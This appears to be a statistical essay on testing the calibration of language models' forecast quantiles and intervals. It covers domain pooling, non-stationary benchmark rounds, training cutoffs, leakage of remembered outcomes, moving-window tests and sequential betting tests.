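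If the questions all come from one domain, the quantities might have a variance of only 0.04. The model and its noise are the same as before, but half the variance in its forecasts is now noise, so the slope is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.04), or 0.5. When the model's centre is twice the typical value for the domain, the quantity is on average only about 1.4 times the typical value.

A good result in the pooled regression mostly shows that the model predicts larger numbers for city populations than for football scores. A user who asks about football scores already knows that populations are larger, and wants to know whether a forecast of five goals rather than three indicates a higher-scoring match.

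Changing the units can also raise the pooled slope. Expressing the silver deficit in ounces instead of millions of ounces changes the recorded value from 117.6 to 117,600,000. This adds 6 to the base-10 logarithms of both the outcome and the forecast, so the point moves parallel to the diagonal and the logarithmic error stays the same. By mixing enough units across questions, an examiner could bring the slope as close to 1 as desired.

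Adding more questions is a poor remedy. Suppose the outcomes also vary unpredictably, with a variance of 0.04. The usual large-sample formula then gives these standard errors for the slope at the median.

| Questions | True slope | Standard error | Distance from 1, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from all domains | 0.99 | 0.006 | 1.8 |
| 125 from one domain | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |

An eighth of the questions provides much stronger evidence, simply because they are similar to one another.

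### Domain indicators

The augmented test can detect the problem without splitting the data. For each domain except one, the examiner adds an indicator variable that is 1 for questions in that domain and 0 for all others. Each domain then has its own intercept, so the slope depends only on differences within domains.

If every domain has a variance of 0.04, the slope falls from 0.99 to 0.5 and the indicators get large coefficients. The median line is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5X for a domain centred on 100 and 0.5 × 6 + 0.5X for one centred on a million, so their intercepts differ by 2. The indicators' coefficients should be 0, so the model clearly fails the test, although someone who knew only its stated values could hardly have improved on them.

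A single slope for all domains may not be enough. If seven domains cover many orders of magnitude and the eighth covers only one, the seven will determine the slope and hide the failure in the eighth. Adding the product of each domain indicator and the stated value lets the slope vary by domain, but adds coefficients to estimate.

How the domains are defined matters more than how many there are. *QuantSightBench* sorts its questions into eight topics, from business, finance and technology (258 questions) to education (55). But business news includes both interest rates of 4% and companies worth trillions of dollars, so topic indicators would not account for most of the variation in size. Indicators for the kind of quantity, such as percentages, deaths or sums of money, would work better. Narrow groups are practical only for the median regression, because too few outcomes fall in the tails.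 Of the 55 education questions, only about three should have outcomes below a correct 5% quantile.

Many news questions have a natural reference value, such as last year's figure. The examiner can divide both the outcome and the stated quantile by it before taking logarithms, so that the regression tests forecasts of growth. A forecast of 105 for a quantity that was 100 last year then has the same value in the regression as a forecast of 1.05 million for one that was a million. Fosten and colleagues similarly forecast growth rates instead of price levels. Dividing by the reference value also makes the test stricter than one of autocalibration alone, because it uses information from outside the forecast. Questions about the same event should still stay together in the bootstrap, as questions from one survey template do.

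### Coverage by the size of the answer

*QuantSightBench* breaks coverage down by the size of the true answer. Most models' 90% intervals covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10. For answers above 100,000, most models' intervals covered less than 65%, and several models' covered less than half. The researchers conclude that models have trouble with scale.

As with the Fermi questions, grouping by the outcome can make even a good forecaster look bad at the extremes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a simulation. Each outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 2/3, and μ varies between cases with variance 1/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and states it, while the "extremist" always states μ + 2.5. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. But among the largest 5% of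 outcomes, the perfect forecaster's is 2.12 and the extremist's is 1.61.

The perfect forecaster did nothing wrong in those cases, since extreme outcomes are partly due to luck. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and only then asks whether its forecast was good. A forecaster who expects to be questioned after such outcomes has a reason to exaggerate.

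Lerch and colleagues give the distribution of the perfect forecast at each outcome, which lets us calculate the coverage of its 90% intervals. The table shows this coverage for three levels of unpredictability, measured as the share of the outcomes' variance that the forecaster can't foresee.

| Distance of the outcome from average, in standard deviations | 67% unpredictable | 50% unpredictable | 1% unpredictable |
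|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| 1 | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| 2 | 51% | 63% | 90% |
| 3 | 8% | 25% | 89% |

All these forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Grouping the cases by the stated value instead gives 90% coverage in every group and column.

The last column applies to pooled news questions if forecasts are typically within a factor of 1.6 and the quantities vary by two orders of magnitude. Coverage then hardly depends on the outcome. A perfect forecaster's coverage would fall to 65% at two standard deviations only if almost half the variance were unpredictable, which would mean typical errors of a factor of more than 20. The forecaster's dilemma is therefore probably not the main reason for the decline in *QuantSightBench*. Lerch and colleagues also found that the effect is serious only when outcomes are fairly hard to predict. Within a single domain, where the middle columns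 may apply, the dilemma could easily produce a decline of this size.

Trouble with scale is only one possible explanation. Many answers between 1 and 10 are small whole numbers, for which even correct intervals often cover more than 90%, and this advantage disappears for large numbers. Large answers also tend to concern different subjects, such as money and populations. The size of an answer also depends on its unit: the silver deficit is in the hundreds when measured in millions of ounces, but among the largest numbers when measured in ounces. The published breakdown shows that the models' intervals missed most of the time for some large answers, but it can't show how far a user should trust an interval of 200,000 to 300,000, because that depends on how often intervals of that size are right.

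A similar problem affects the researchers' evidence that models widen their intervals when they are less accurate. They divide both the width of each interval and the error of its midpoint by the true answer, and find that the two ratios rise together. But the ratios can rise together even if the width never changes, because a small true answer inflates both. If a model always gives the interval 50 to 150, the relative width is 1 and the relative error is 0 when the true answer is 100, but they are 5 and 4 when it is 20. Dividing by the stated median instead would remove this effect.

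Regrouping the existing answers by their stated medians would require no new forecasts. Chen, Liang and colleagues already sort questions by difficulty using only information from the forecasts, such as the typical relative width of the 90% intervals, and never the outcome.

Some of the published evidence passes this test. *QuantSightBench* also groups answers by how many rounds of searching the model did, which is known before the outcome. Across all models, coverage was about 86% after one round and 65% after five. A calibrated model would have covered 90% in both groups by widening its intervals on the questions that needed more searching. These figures combine 11 models that behave differently, so the pattern may be weaker within each one. But the number of rounds would be a good variable to add to the augmented test, and users who can see it already have a reason to distrust intervals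 produced after many rounds.

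## When the questions or the model change between rounds

Forecasting benchmarks need new questions as models' training data comes to cover the old ones. Suppose a benchmark publishes 250 numerical questions each quarter, a model states quantiles for all of them, and an examiner runs the joint test on the 1,000 results after a year. The test assumes stationarity, meaning that stated quantiles and outcomes have the same joint distribution in every round. Four sets of news questions are unlikely to meet this assumption exactly, but only some departures from it matter.

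### Where the test relies on stationarity

Each regression estimates one pair of true coefficients, the pair that minimises expected check loss. If the distribution changes between rounds, each round has its own pair, and the pooled regression estimates the pair that minimises the average expected loss over all four rounds.

The pooled intercept and slope may not describe any of the rounds. Suppose the stated medians are all close to 2 in one round and close to 6 in the next, and the true medians are 1 higher than stated in the first round and 1 lower in the second. The slope is 1 within each round, but the pooled line passes near the points (2, 3) and (6, 5), so it has slope 0.5 and intercept 2. The examiner would probably attribute the low slope to noise in the stated medians, when it was caused by a bias that changed direction between rounds.

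Estimation also relies on stationarity. In a stationary record, each new round brings the estimates closer to the same true values. If the slope falls a little every quarter, a longer record gives a more precise estimate of the average slope, but most of the slopes in that average no longer apply.

The bootstrap copies blocks from anywhere in the record, which assumes that questions from January and October are interchangeable. One resample may contain 300 questions from the first round and another may contain 200, although the real record has 250. If the true coefficients differ between rounds, these changing shares add variation that a repeat of the same four rounds would not have, which makes the critical value too high. A round with much larger quantities than the others can also largely determine the slope, in which case the test effectively uses 250 questions instead of 1,000.

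### Changes that do no harm

If a stated quantile is right in every round given its value, it is also right in the pooled data. With P_r for probabilities within round r,

P(Y ≤ x | X = x) = Σ_r P(round r | X = x) · P_r(Y ≤ x | X = x) = Σ_r P(round r | X = x) · τ = τ.

The pooled probability is a weighted average of numbers that all equal τ, so it equals τ whatever the weights are. Outcomes can become larger or more volatile from one round to the next. For example, when the model states a 90% quantile of 90, outcomes might be spread evenly from 0 to 100 in one round and from 81 to 91 in the next. Both distributions have a 90% quantile of 90.

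The true coefficients are then 0 and 1 in every round and in every mix of rounds, but the proof that the false alarm rate approaches 5% no longer applies. The critical value will probably still be about right if the questions are independent and no round dominates, because the true coefficients are the same whatever share of a resample each round makes up.

### Changes that do harm

Some forecasts are calibrated only for a particular mix of questions, as the health example with young and elderly adults showed. Suppose a model states the same value as its 90% quantile for easy questions and hard ones, and outcomes exceed it on 4% of the easy questions and 28% of the hard ones. If three-quarters of the questions are easy, outcomes exceed the stated value 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 28% = 10% of the time, and the model is autocalibrated. If the next round has equal numbers of easy and hard questions,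 the rate rises to 16%, although the model has not changed.

The rate is 4% plus 24 percentage points times the share of hard questions, so it stays between 8% and 12% only while that share is between one-sixth and one-third.

The mix of easy and hard questions matters only among questions with the same stated value. If the model had recognised the hard questions and stated a suitably higher quantile for them, the benchmark could have added any number of them without harm. In *QuantSightBench*, models seem to have done this only partly, since coverage was about 86% on questions answered after one round of searching but 65% on those answered after five. At those rates, coverage would fall from 81% to about 76% if the share of five-round questions rose from 25% to 50% and the rest were one-round questions.

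### Errors that cancel between rounds

Pooling can also hide errors that a separate test of each round would find. Suppose outcomes exceed a model's 90% quantile on 10 of 250 questions in one round and on 40 of 250 in the next. Each count is more than three standard errors from the expected 25, but the pooled count is 50 of 500, which is the expected 10%. If the errors are opposite at every stated value, and the stated values have the same distribution in both rounds, the true intercept of the pooled regression is exactly 0 and the true slope is exactly 1.

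Wrong slopes can cancel in the same way. Suppose the true median is 0.8 times the stated median X in the first round and 1.2 times X in the second, with standard normal noise. The chance that the outcome falls below a stated value x is Φ(0.2x) in the first round and Φ(−0.2x) in the second, where Φ is the normal distribution function. These two probabilities average one half for every x, so the pooled slope is 1 no matter how many questions the examiner collects.

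Testing more quantile levels may not help, because intervals that are too wide in one round and too narrow in another can cancel out at both bounds. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasts, makes the same objection to average coverage and also calculates coverage in moving windows of 100 observations. Coverage in a window of that size varies by about 3 percentage points by chance, even when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and its errors are independent.

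### New sources of questions

The mix of questions depends heavily on their sources. Paleka, Goel and colleagues note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that half of the 6,402 questions in one breakdown of ForecastBench, a regularly updated benchmark, came from a single database of armed conflicts. Prediction markets have their own biases; Polymarket's users, for instance, favour cryptocurrency and sports. Adding or dropping one source could therefore change the mix of questions in a round considerably.

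Writing questions afterwards from news reports also changes which outcomes appear. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down early in 2025. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have been asked for its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the answer would have been zero. But journalists write little about a company after it closes, so a question writer who works from later news will probably miss it. A good 5% quantile allows for such failures, so if the benchmark leaves them out, the quantile will look too low until a round of questions written in advance includes them again.

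A benchmark that keeps only resolved questions has a similar problem. If a question asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 and it resolved in 2024, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark had resolved early in this way, and that the resolution date made at least 10% of the questions in another trivial to forecast.

These were yes-or-no questions, but questions about durations have the same weakness. Suppose strikes last 60 days on average and follow an exponential distribution, so the correct 90% quantile is 138 days. If a quarterly round includes only strikes that began and ended within the quarter, no outcome can exceed about 90 days, and the correct quantile will look much too high.

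### Questions that models failed

Benchmark makers often want harder questions as models improve, and they can get them by keeping the questions that earlier models got wrong. Selecting questions this way can make even a calibrated model look overconfident.

Suppose an old model gives calibrated 90% intervals for 1,000 candidate questions and misses 100 of them. The benchmark's makers keep those 100 and a random 300 of the other 900, so the old model's coverage on the kept questions is 75%. A new model's 90% intervals are also calibrated over all 1,000 questions. It misses 50 of the 100 questions the old model missed and 50 of the other 900. It should miss about 67 of the 400 kept questions, so its coverage should be about 83%.

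Keeping the questions an earlier model failed selects partly for surprising outcomes, which no forecaster could have anticipated. Choosing questions by a feature visible in advance, such as an obscure topic, would be fairer because a good forecaster could respond with wider intervals.

Difficulty affects stated confidence even without this kind of filtering. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, varied between question sets. Shrinking the radius within which an answer counted as correct made a task harder and increased overconfidence. These results concern confidence in an answer, but an interval also requires the model to judge how close its best guess is likely to be.

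### Changes to the model

A provider can change a model without changing the name or address (the "endpoint") that customers use to reach it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists new weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure as possible changes. It also cites a 2023 case in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in three months.

Paleka and colleagues are less worried, because most providers give each model a version whose weights stay fixed after release. The behaviour of such a version can still change, however. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked the token probabilities of 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them (15%). All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which different companies host in different ways. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM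 APIs* (2026) introduced a cheaper method that needs only the text a model produces, and tried it on 131 endpoints.

These methods are designed to detect very small changes, many of which would hardly move a stated quantile. None of the studies measured the effect on intervals. The closest evidence is that GPT-4o's coverage fell from 77% to 69% between two runs of the stock-return experiment, but an update is only a possible explanation. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model a developer documents may not be the one its customers receive, so an examiner who records the version name may still not know which model was tested.

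The system around the model can change as well. A forecasting system may use the model's only answer in one round, then generate 16 answers in the next and pick the one with the highest stated confidence. This favours answers whose confidence is too high by chance. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) found that this kind of selection increased miscalibration in all 126 of its runs. Its confidence thresholds should have kept errors to 5% for single answers, but when the most confident of 16 answers was picked, the error rate exceeded 5% for 44 of 67 pairs of models. Picking the narrowest of 16 intervals would presumably cause the same problem.

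### Distance from the training cutoff

Time passes between rounds even if the model and the type of question stay the same. Suppose a quantity changes each quarter by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model without web access has learned the quantity's value at its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. It always gives the correct 90% interval for one quarter after the cutoff, which is that value plus or minus 1.645.

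| Quarters since the cutoff | Coverage | Intercepts at 5% and 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 76% | −0.68, 0.68 |
| 3 | 66% | −1.20, 1.20 |
| 4 | 59% | −1.65, 1.65 |

The slope is 1 in every round, and average coverage over the year is 73%. Coverage in the fifth quarter will be 54%, which neither the good first round nor the yearly average predicts. A model given the date and its own training cutoff could avoid the problem by widening its intervals.

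Real models seem to forecast less well as time passes after their training cutoffs. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models on yes-or-no questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' documented cutoffs. Relative to human forecasters, four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half. Since the answers couldn't have been in the training data, the likely reason is that the data was more informative about the period just after the cutoffs.

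However, less accurate forecasts are not always worse calibrated. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared three models' stated confidence on questions from before and after their cutoffs. On questions about dates, answered without web search, calibration error fell after the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.28 for DeepSeek R1 and from 0.31 to 0.25 for Claude Sonnet, but rose slightly for the third model. With web search, it rose for two of the three. The questions before and after each cutoff were not the same, so differences in difficulty may explain some of these changes.

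### Inflation forecasts in real time

*ChatMacro*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published in February 2026, compares a model's real-time forecasts with forecasts it made later as if it were at earlier dates. From May 2024 to June 2025, Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo every hour to forecast US consumer price inflation for the current month and the next twelve. They later gave it almost the same prompt with dates from January 2019 to April 2024, and told it to use only what it would have known at the time.

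The table compares the forecasts for the current month with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Directional errors are months in which the forecast and inflation moved in different directions.

| | Simulated, before the cutoff | Simulated, after the cutoff | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.080 |
| Squared error, Cleveland Fed | 0.098 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
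| Ratio | 2.2 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| Directional errors, GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | 67% | 54% |
| Directional errors, Cleveland Fed | 18% | 8% | 15% |

GPT-4 Turbo's squared error was smallest in real time because inflation had become much steadier. Alam and colleagues therefore prefer the ratio, which shows that the model did far worse against the benchmark after its cutoff than before. The middle column also used simulated dates, so the decline seems to come from passing the cutoff, not from the switch to real time. But that column covers only 12 months, and the real-time column only 14. Although the hourly requests produced nearly 10,000 answers about the current month, there were only 14 outcomes to compare them with.

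Some of the simulated forecasts suggest that the model used information from after the date given in the prompt. When the prompt set the date as May 2021, 17.5% of the model's inflation forecasts for May 2022 were 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure for May 2022 was 8.53%.

In real time, the model's forecasts for the following year hardly changed from month to month, so the slope of a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression would be very noisy. Giving the model search results made its forecasts change more, but not necessarily become more accurate.

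### Remembered outcomes

Telling a model to ignore later events is therefore an unreliable way to create extra rounds of questions. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) measured the effect with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). The score rose by about 0.13 at GPT-5.1's cutoff in September 2024 and by about 0.17 at DeepSeek-V3.2's in January 2025. Human forecasters found the questions before and after about equally hard, with scores of 0.232 and 0.243.

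Zhang and Stadie show that comparing average scores before and after a cutoff can't separate memory from recent knowledge. A sudden jump at the cutoff is better evidence of memory, because ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. They found no statistically significant jump in any of four leading models. A more sensitive comparison with archived forecasts did find one, of 0.078, for GPT-5.5. Their tests could miss effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, but should have detected jumps as large as those in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. The two studies used different questions, prompts and model versions, and it is not clear which difference explains the disagreement.

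Zhang and Stadie also planted leaks by further training two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B on the same text, except that only one copy's documents stated how the events had turned out. With 64 such documents per question, the leak reduced the squared error by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Tests of outer quantiles depend on surprising outcomes, which are scarce, and leakage distorts the forecasts of those outcomes the most.

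A simple model of leakage shows how an overconfident forecaster could pass the test. Zhang and Stadie assume that memory moves a forecast part of the way towards the outcome. If it moves the forecast halfway, the error halves and the squared error falls to a quarter, so partial memory gives three-quarters of the reduction in squared error that complete memory would.

Suppose a model's 90% intervals are half as wide as they should be, and so contain only 59% of outcomes in a clean round. If memory of the outcomes moves the centre of every interval halfway to the outcome, the errors are also halved and coverage rises to 90%. When the quantities vary much more than the errors, the regressions' intercepts will be close to 0 and their slopes close to 1, so the model will pass this round but fail the next clean one.

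Using only questions from after the cutoff avoids this, if the examiner knows the date. OpenAI has given both April and December 2023 for GPT-4 Turbo. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4's official cutoff is January 2025, but its own answer when asked is April 2024. For Claude Opus 4.7, *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) gives early 2025, and Zhang and Stadie give January 2026.

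Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. *QuantSightBench* required only that the cutoff come before September 2025, when its first questions resolved. GPT-5.4's documented cutoff is August 2025, which leaves almost no gap for the earliest questions.

### Forecasts with a false date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested whether the date in a prompt affects a model's forecasts. They gave three open-weight models the US interest rate, growth and inflation for a given date and asked for forecasts one year ahead. One prompt gave the true date, such as May 2005, and another dated the same figures February 2030. In both, they told the model to ignore everything later than three years before the true date, except the figures supplied. If the models followed this instruction, the date should have made little difference.

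The researchers collected 100 forecasts per prompt for each of 80 quarters and compared the two distributions. All three models failed for all three economic variables, even after a correction for the number of tests. The differences were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic in 2020. With figures from November 2008, for example, the models predicted lower growth when given the true date, usually because they recognised the start of a recession.

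The models also failed a second version of the test, which allowed them to use what they knew up to the true date. This result could reflect memory of later events or legitimate background knowledge, which the models will lack in future rounds. Some of the differences may come from sensitivity to the date itself. For example, Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month in the prompt. But Eliseev and Seleznev found such effects too small to explain most of the results.

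A model given a date can also misjudge which figures were available then. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found that, for a typical day in the past, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was likely to treat at least some major economic data as released when they had not been. It also found signs that later values influenced the model's estimates of earlier ones.

*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) finds that a date can prompt larger open models to recall outcomes. It is harder to establish whether this recall improves their forecasts, since the paper warns that comparisons of forecast accuracy have little statistical power with the data available in macroeconomics.

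### The shortage of evidence on intervals

Most of this research did not ask for intervals.

| Study | Answers it used | Suitability for the joint test |
|---|---|---|
| *QuantSightBench* | 90% intervals | Suitable, but only one round |
| Alam and colleagues | One number per month, requested hourly | Sampled intervals only |
| Eliseev and Seleznev | 100 single numbers per prompt | Sampled intervals only |
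| Crane and colleagues | Single estimates of past values | Not forecasts |
| Zhang and Stadie | Probabilities of events | No quantiles |
| *Simulated Ignorance Fails* | Probabilities of events | No quantiles |

Crane and colleagues wanted single numbers, so when their first prompts produced many ranges, they told the model to stop giving ranges. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* also deals with probabilities. These studies are good evidence that the relation between forecasts and outcomes changes, but they don't show how far stated quantiles would move in response. A model that became less accurate after its cutoff might also widen its intervals by the right amount.

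### What a pass says about the next round

Fosten and colleagues take a pass to suggest that the forecasts need no recalibration. This applies to further questions from the same distribution. A user can extend it to the next round if the model and the system around it are unchanged, the questions come from the same sources by the same selection rule, and the time since the cutoff is similar. Even then, a pass on 250 questions is weak evidence, since a test that simply counts exceedances would accept a 90% quantile that outcomes exceeded about 6% to 14% of the time.

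Passing the test on several rounds combined is better evidence only if the rounds also look similar when tested separately. Suppose the true rate at which outcomes exceed a model's 90% quantile varies between rounds, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the rates are roughly normal, about one round in three will have a true rate below 6% or above 14%, however many questions it has. The average over four rounds of 250 questions has a standard error of 2.2 points, but an examiner who treats the 1,000 questions as independent will calculate a standard error of 0.9 points. About 40% of the time, that examiner would wrongly conclude that the model's long-run rate is not 10%.

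Tests of time-series models suggest that a good result can carry over poorly to new data. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) tested such models on data that arrived after their release. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 consistently led benchmarks with fixed data but ranked near the bottom of their class for stability over time.

A pass on simulated past dates justifies very little confidence in real-time forecasts, because the model may have remembered the outcomes. An earlier pass also needs new evidence to support it after the model is updated or the benchmark makers start keeping only difficult questions. But if outcomes exceed the stated quantile too often in every group of questions, that failure will persist in any new mix of the same groups.

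## Tests that allow for change over time

The joint test misses errors that reverse between rounds because it fits one line to all the rounds. An examiner can instead fit a line to each round, search the record for the stretch where the forecasts did worst, or bet against the forecasts one at a time as outcomes arrive. Keeping the model and the types of question the same also produces a better record.

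### A separate line for each round

The augmented test can include the round itself as a variable. Let D_r be 1 for questions in round r and 0 otherwise. The examiner adds this indicator and its product with the stated quantile X for every round after the first:

Y = α + βX + Σ_r (γ_r D_r + δ_r D_r X) + ε.

The first round then has intercept α and slope β, while round r has intercept α + γ_r and slope β + δ_r. Under the null hypothesis, β is 1 and α and all the γ_r and δ_r are 0. Fosten and colleagues require added variables to be stationary and to be ones the forecaster could have known. The round number meets the second requirement, but an indicator that is 1 in one part of the record and 0 elsewhere isn't stationary, so their proof doesn't cover this regression.

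The indicators alone are enough if only the intercept changes. In the earlier example of a bias that changed direction between rounds, adding them would raise the slope from 0.5 to 1 and give intercepts of 1 and −1. Detecting slopes whose deviations from 1 cancel, such as 0.8 and 1.2, also requires the products.

An augmented regression that includes all the products fits the same lines as a separate regression for each round, but its test statistic is different. Suppose the slopes are 1.2 in the first round and 1.0 in the second. In the separate regressions, the squared deviations of the slopes from 1 are 0.04 and 0. The augmented regression has a slope deviation of 0.2 and a product coefficient of −0.2, and the squares of these add up to 0.08. If the examiner uses the second round as the base instead, the squares add up to 0.04. It is simpler to fit each round separately, multiply its squared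 deviations by its number of questions, and add up the results, since this doesn't depend on a choice of base.

This resembles the multivariate version of the test but needs a different bootstrap. The multivariate version draws the same months from every series, but questions in the January round have no counterparts in the April round. The examiner should therefore draw 250 questions from the first round, independently draw another 250 from the second, and so on, keeping clusters of related questions together. The examiner then compares each round's resampled coefficients with that round's estimates. This procedure would not account for dependence between rounds, which would arise if two rounds included questions about the same war.

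Fitting a separate line to each round requires stationarity only within rounds, but it reduces power against errors that don't change. With four rounds of 250 questions, a constant error adds as much to the combined statistic from the separate fits as to the pooled statistic from all 1,000 questions, but noise adds about four times as much. For a Wald test at one quantile level, with enough questions to give the pooled test 80% power, the four-round test has about 56% and needs about 1.6 times as many questions to reach 80%. The problem is worse in the tails, because only 12 or 13 outcomes per round should exceed a correct 95% quantile. Separate lines are realistic for the median and perhaps the quartiles.

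### Moving windows

Changes can also occur partway through a round. Economists encountered this problem with the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts. Romer and Romer (2000) tested the forecasts with Mincer-Zarnowitz regressions over the full record and found no evidence against the forecasts. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*, point out that the forecasts were too low in the 1970s, when oil prices kept rising unexpectedly, and too high in the 1980s, when the Federal Reserve was bringing inflation down. Over the whole period, these errors roughly cancelled.

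Their test regresses the forecast error on a constant and the forecast. This is the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression with the forecast subtracted from both sides, so both coefficients θ should be 0. They run it on the first m observations of the test period, then move the window forward by one observation and run it again, up to the end of the record. Each window j gives a Wald statistic

W_j = m · θ̂_j′ V̂⁻¹ θ̂_j,

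where V̂ estimates the covariance matrix of √m·θ̂_j. The test uses the largest W_j. It found more evidence against the Federal Reserve's forecasts, and against two surveys of private forecasters, than the usual full-record tests had.

For a single window chosen in advance, the 5% critical value would be 5.99, as in the ordinary Wald test. It is higher for the largest of many statistics. If each window covers a quarter of the record, four of the windows don't overlap. The largest of four independent statistics exceeds 8.73 about 5% of the time, and the overlapping windows raise the critical value further. In an appendix, Rossi and Sekhposyan derive the large-sample distribution of the largest statistic in terms of Brownian motion, the continuous random path that a sum of many small independent shocks approaches. The critical values depend on the window's share of the record and the number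 of coefficients.

That derivation requires observations in time order, and enough of them that every window is itself a large sample. If a benchmark publishes 250 questions on one day, they have no time order, and sorting them differently would change which questions share a window, and possibly the result. Smaller windows would not make up for having too few observations. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, note that in simulations of a related test, windows covering a tenth of the record gave the wrong false alarm rate, while larger windows had less power to detect changes. Rossi and Sekhposyan also warn that if nothing changes over time, their test has less power than the ordinary one in small samples, because each window uses only part of the data.

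The proofs behind the critical values don't cover quantile regression. They use the explicit formula for least-squares coefficients and assume that forecast errors vary smoothly with the forecasting model's parameters. Quantile regression has no such formula, and its conditions depend on whether each outcome is above or below a line, so they jump when the line crosses an outcome. The sampling error of a fitted quantile also depends on how densely outcomes cluster near it. If outcomes become more spread out halfway through the year, the coefficients become noisier even for a perfect forecaster, and a single V̂ for all windows would be wrong. If that density is stable, the same limiting distribution may well hold for quantiles.

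An examiner can avoid the difficulty by working with exceedances instead of fitted lines. If a stated 95% quantile is correct, the outcome exceeds it with probability 5%, however spread out the outcomes are. For each window, the examiner can calculate the excess number of exceedances and the correlation between exceedances and the stated values, which together determine whether the regression's intercept is 0 and its slope 1. To find the critical value, the examiner keeps the stated values, generates random exceedances with probability 5%, and repeats the whole search several thousand times. This method is valid if the questions are independent and the forecasts don't depend on earlier outcomes. With windows of 250 questions, however, the test still relies on about 12 exceedances per window.

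Very short episodes are a separate problem. Iacone and colleagues show that one enormous shock can make a test based on average losses ineffective. If one of T observations has a huge value D, the average and its estimated standard error are both about D/T, so their ratio stays near 1 however large D is. They recommend excluding such an episode from the main test and examining it separately. If its date is known, the examiner can compare its squared deviation with those at all other dates. Exceedances are less vulnerable because each miss counts once, whatever its size. But an upheaval that affects five questions can add at most five exceedances, which will go unnoticed in a long window.

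The scan test in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) searches every period above a minimum length, so it doesn't require a fixed window length. It finds critical values with a bootstrap designed for very large numbers of periods. The test checks whether one forecast beats another in any period, not whether a forecast is calibrated. An examiner could use it to test calibration indirectly by comparing the check loss of the stated quantiles with that of quantiles corrected on earlier data. If the test finds that the corrected quantiles have lower loss over some period, the stated ones were miscalibrated there.

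### Betting against a stated quantile

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, instead have an examiner bet against the forecaster. The examiner starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by some factor after each outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, the expected factor is at most 1, so the examiner cannot expect to make money. A large stake is therefore evidence that the forecasts are miscalibrated. Statisticians call such a factor an e-value.

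For a stated 95% quantile, the examiner could multiply the stake by 2.9 if the outcome exceeds it and by 0.9 if not. If the quantile is right, the expected factor is

0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1.

This calculation depends only on the probability of an exceedance. The expected factor therefore remains 1 whatever the distribution of the outcomes, even if they are measured in deaths in one round and dollars in the next. The stake carries over from round to round without any assumption of stationarity.

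By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The examiner can therefore reject the forecasts at the 5% level as soon as the stake reaches 20, without fixing the number of questions in advance. With an ordinary test, checking the results every week and stopping at the first significant one would produce too many false alarms.

If outcomes actually exceed the stated quantile 20% of the time, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

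0.2 × log 2.9 + 0.8 × log 0.9 ≈ 0.129

per question. Since log 20 is about 3.00, the stake should pass 20 after roughly 23 questions. Smaller errors take much longer. The last column of the table shows the result if the examiner knew the true rate and chose the factors that make the stake grow fastest.

| True exceedance rate | Questions needed with factors 2.9 and 0.9 | Questions needed with the best factors |
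|---|---|---|
| 8% | The stake tends to shrink | 371 |
| 10% | 257 | 145 |
| 20% | 23 | 21 |
| 40% | 8 | 5 |

The best factors are the true probability of each result divided by its probability under the null hypothesis. If the true exceedance rate is 10% and the null rate is 5%, they are 0.10/0.05 = 2 after an exceedance and 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.95 otherwise. An examiner doesn't know the true rate, but can estimate it from earlier questions and update the factors before each new one. Arnold and colleagues similarly fit a distribution to past results and bet that the next result will follow it.

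A bet on too many exceedances loses money if the stated quantile is too high. The opposite bet multiplies the stake by 0.05 after an exceedance and by 1.05 otherwise, which also has an expected factor of 1. The examiner can split the initial stake equally between the two bets. If the second half is lost, the first must grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes about 29 questions instead of 23 when the true exceedance rate is 20%.

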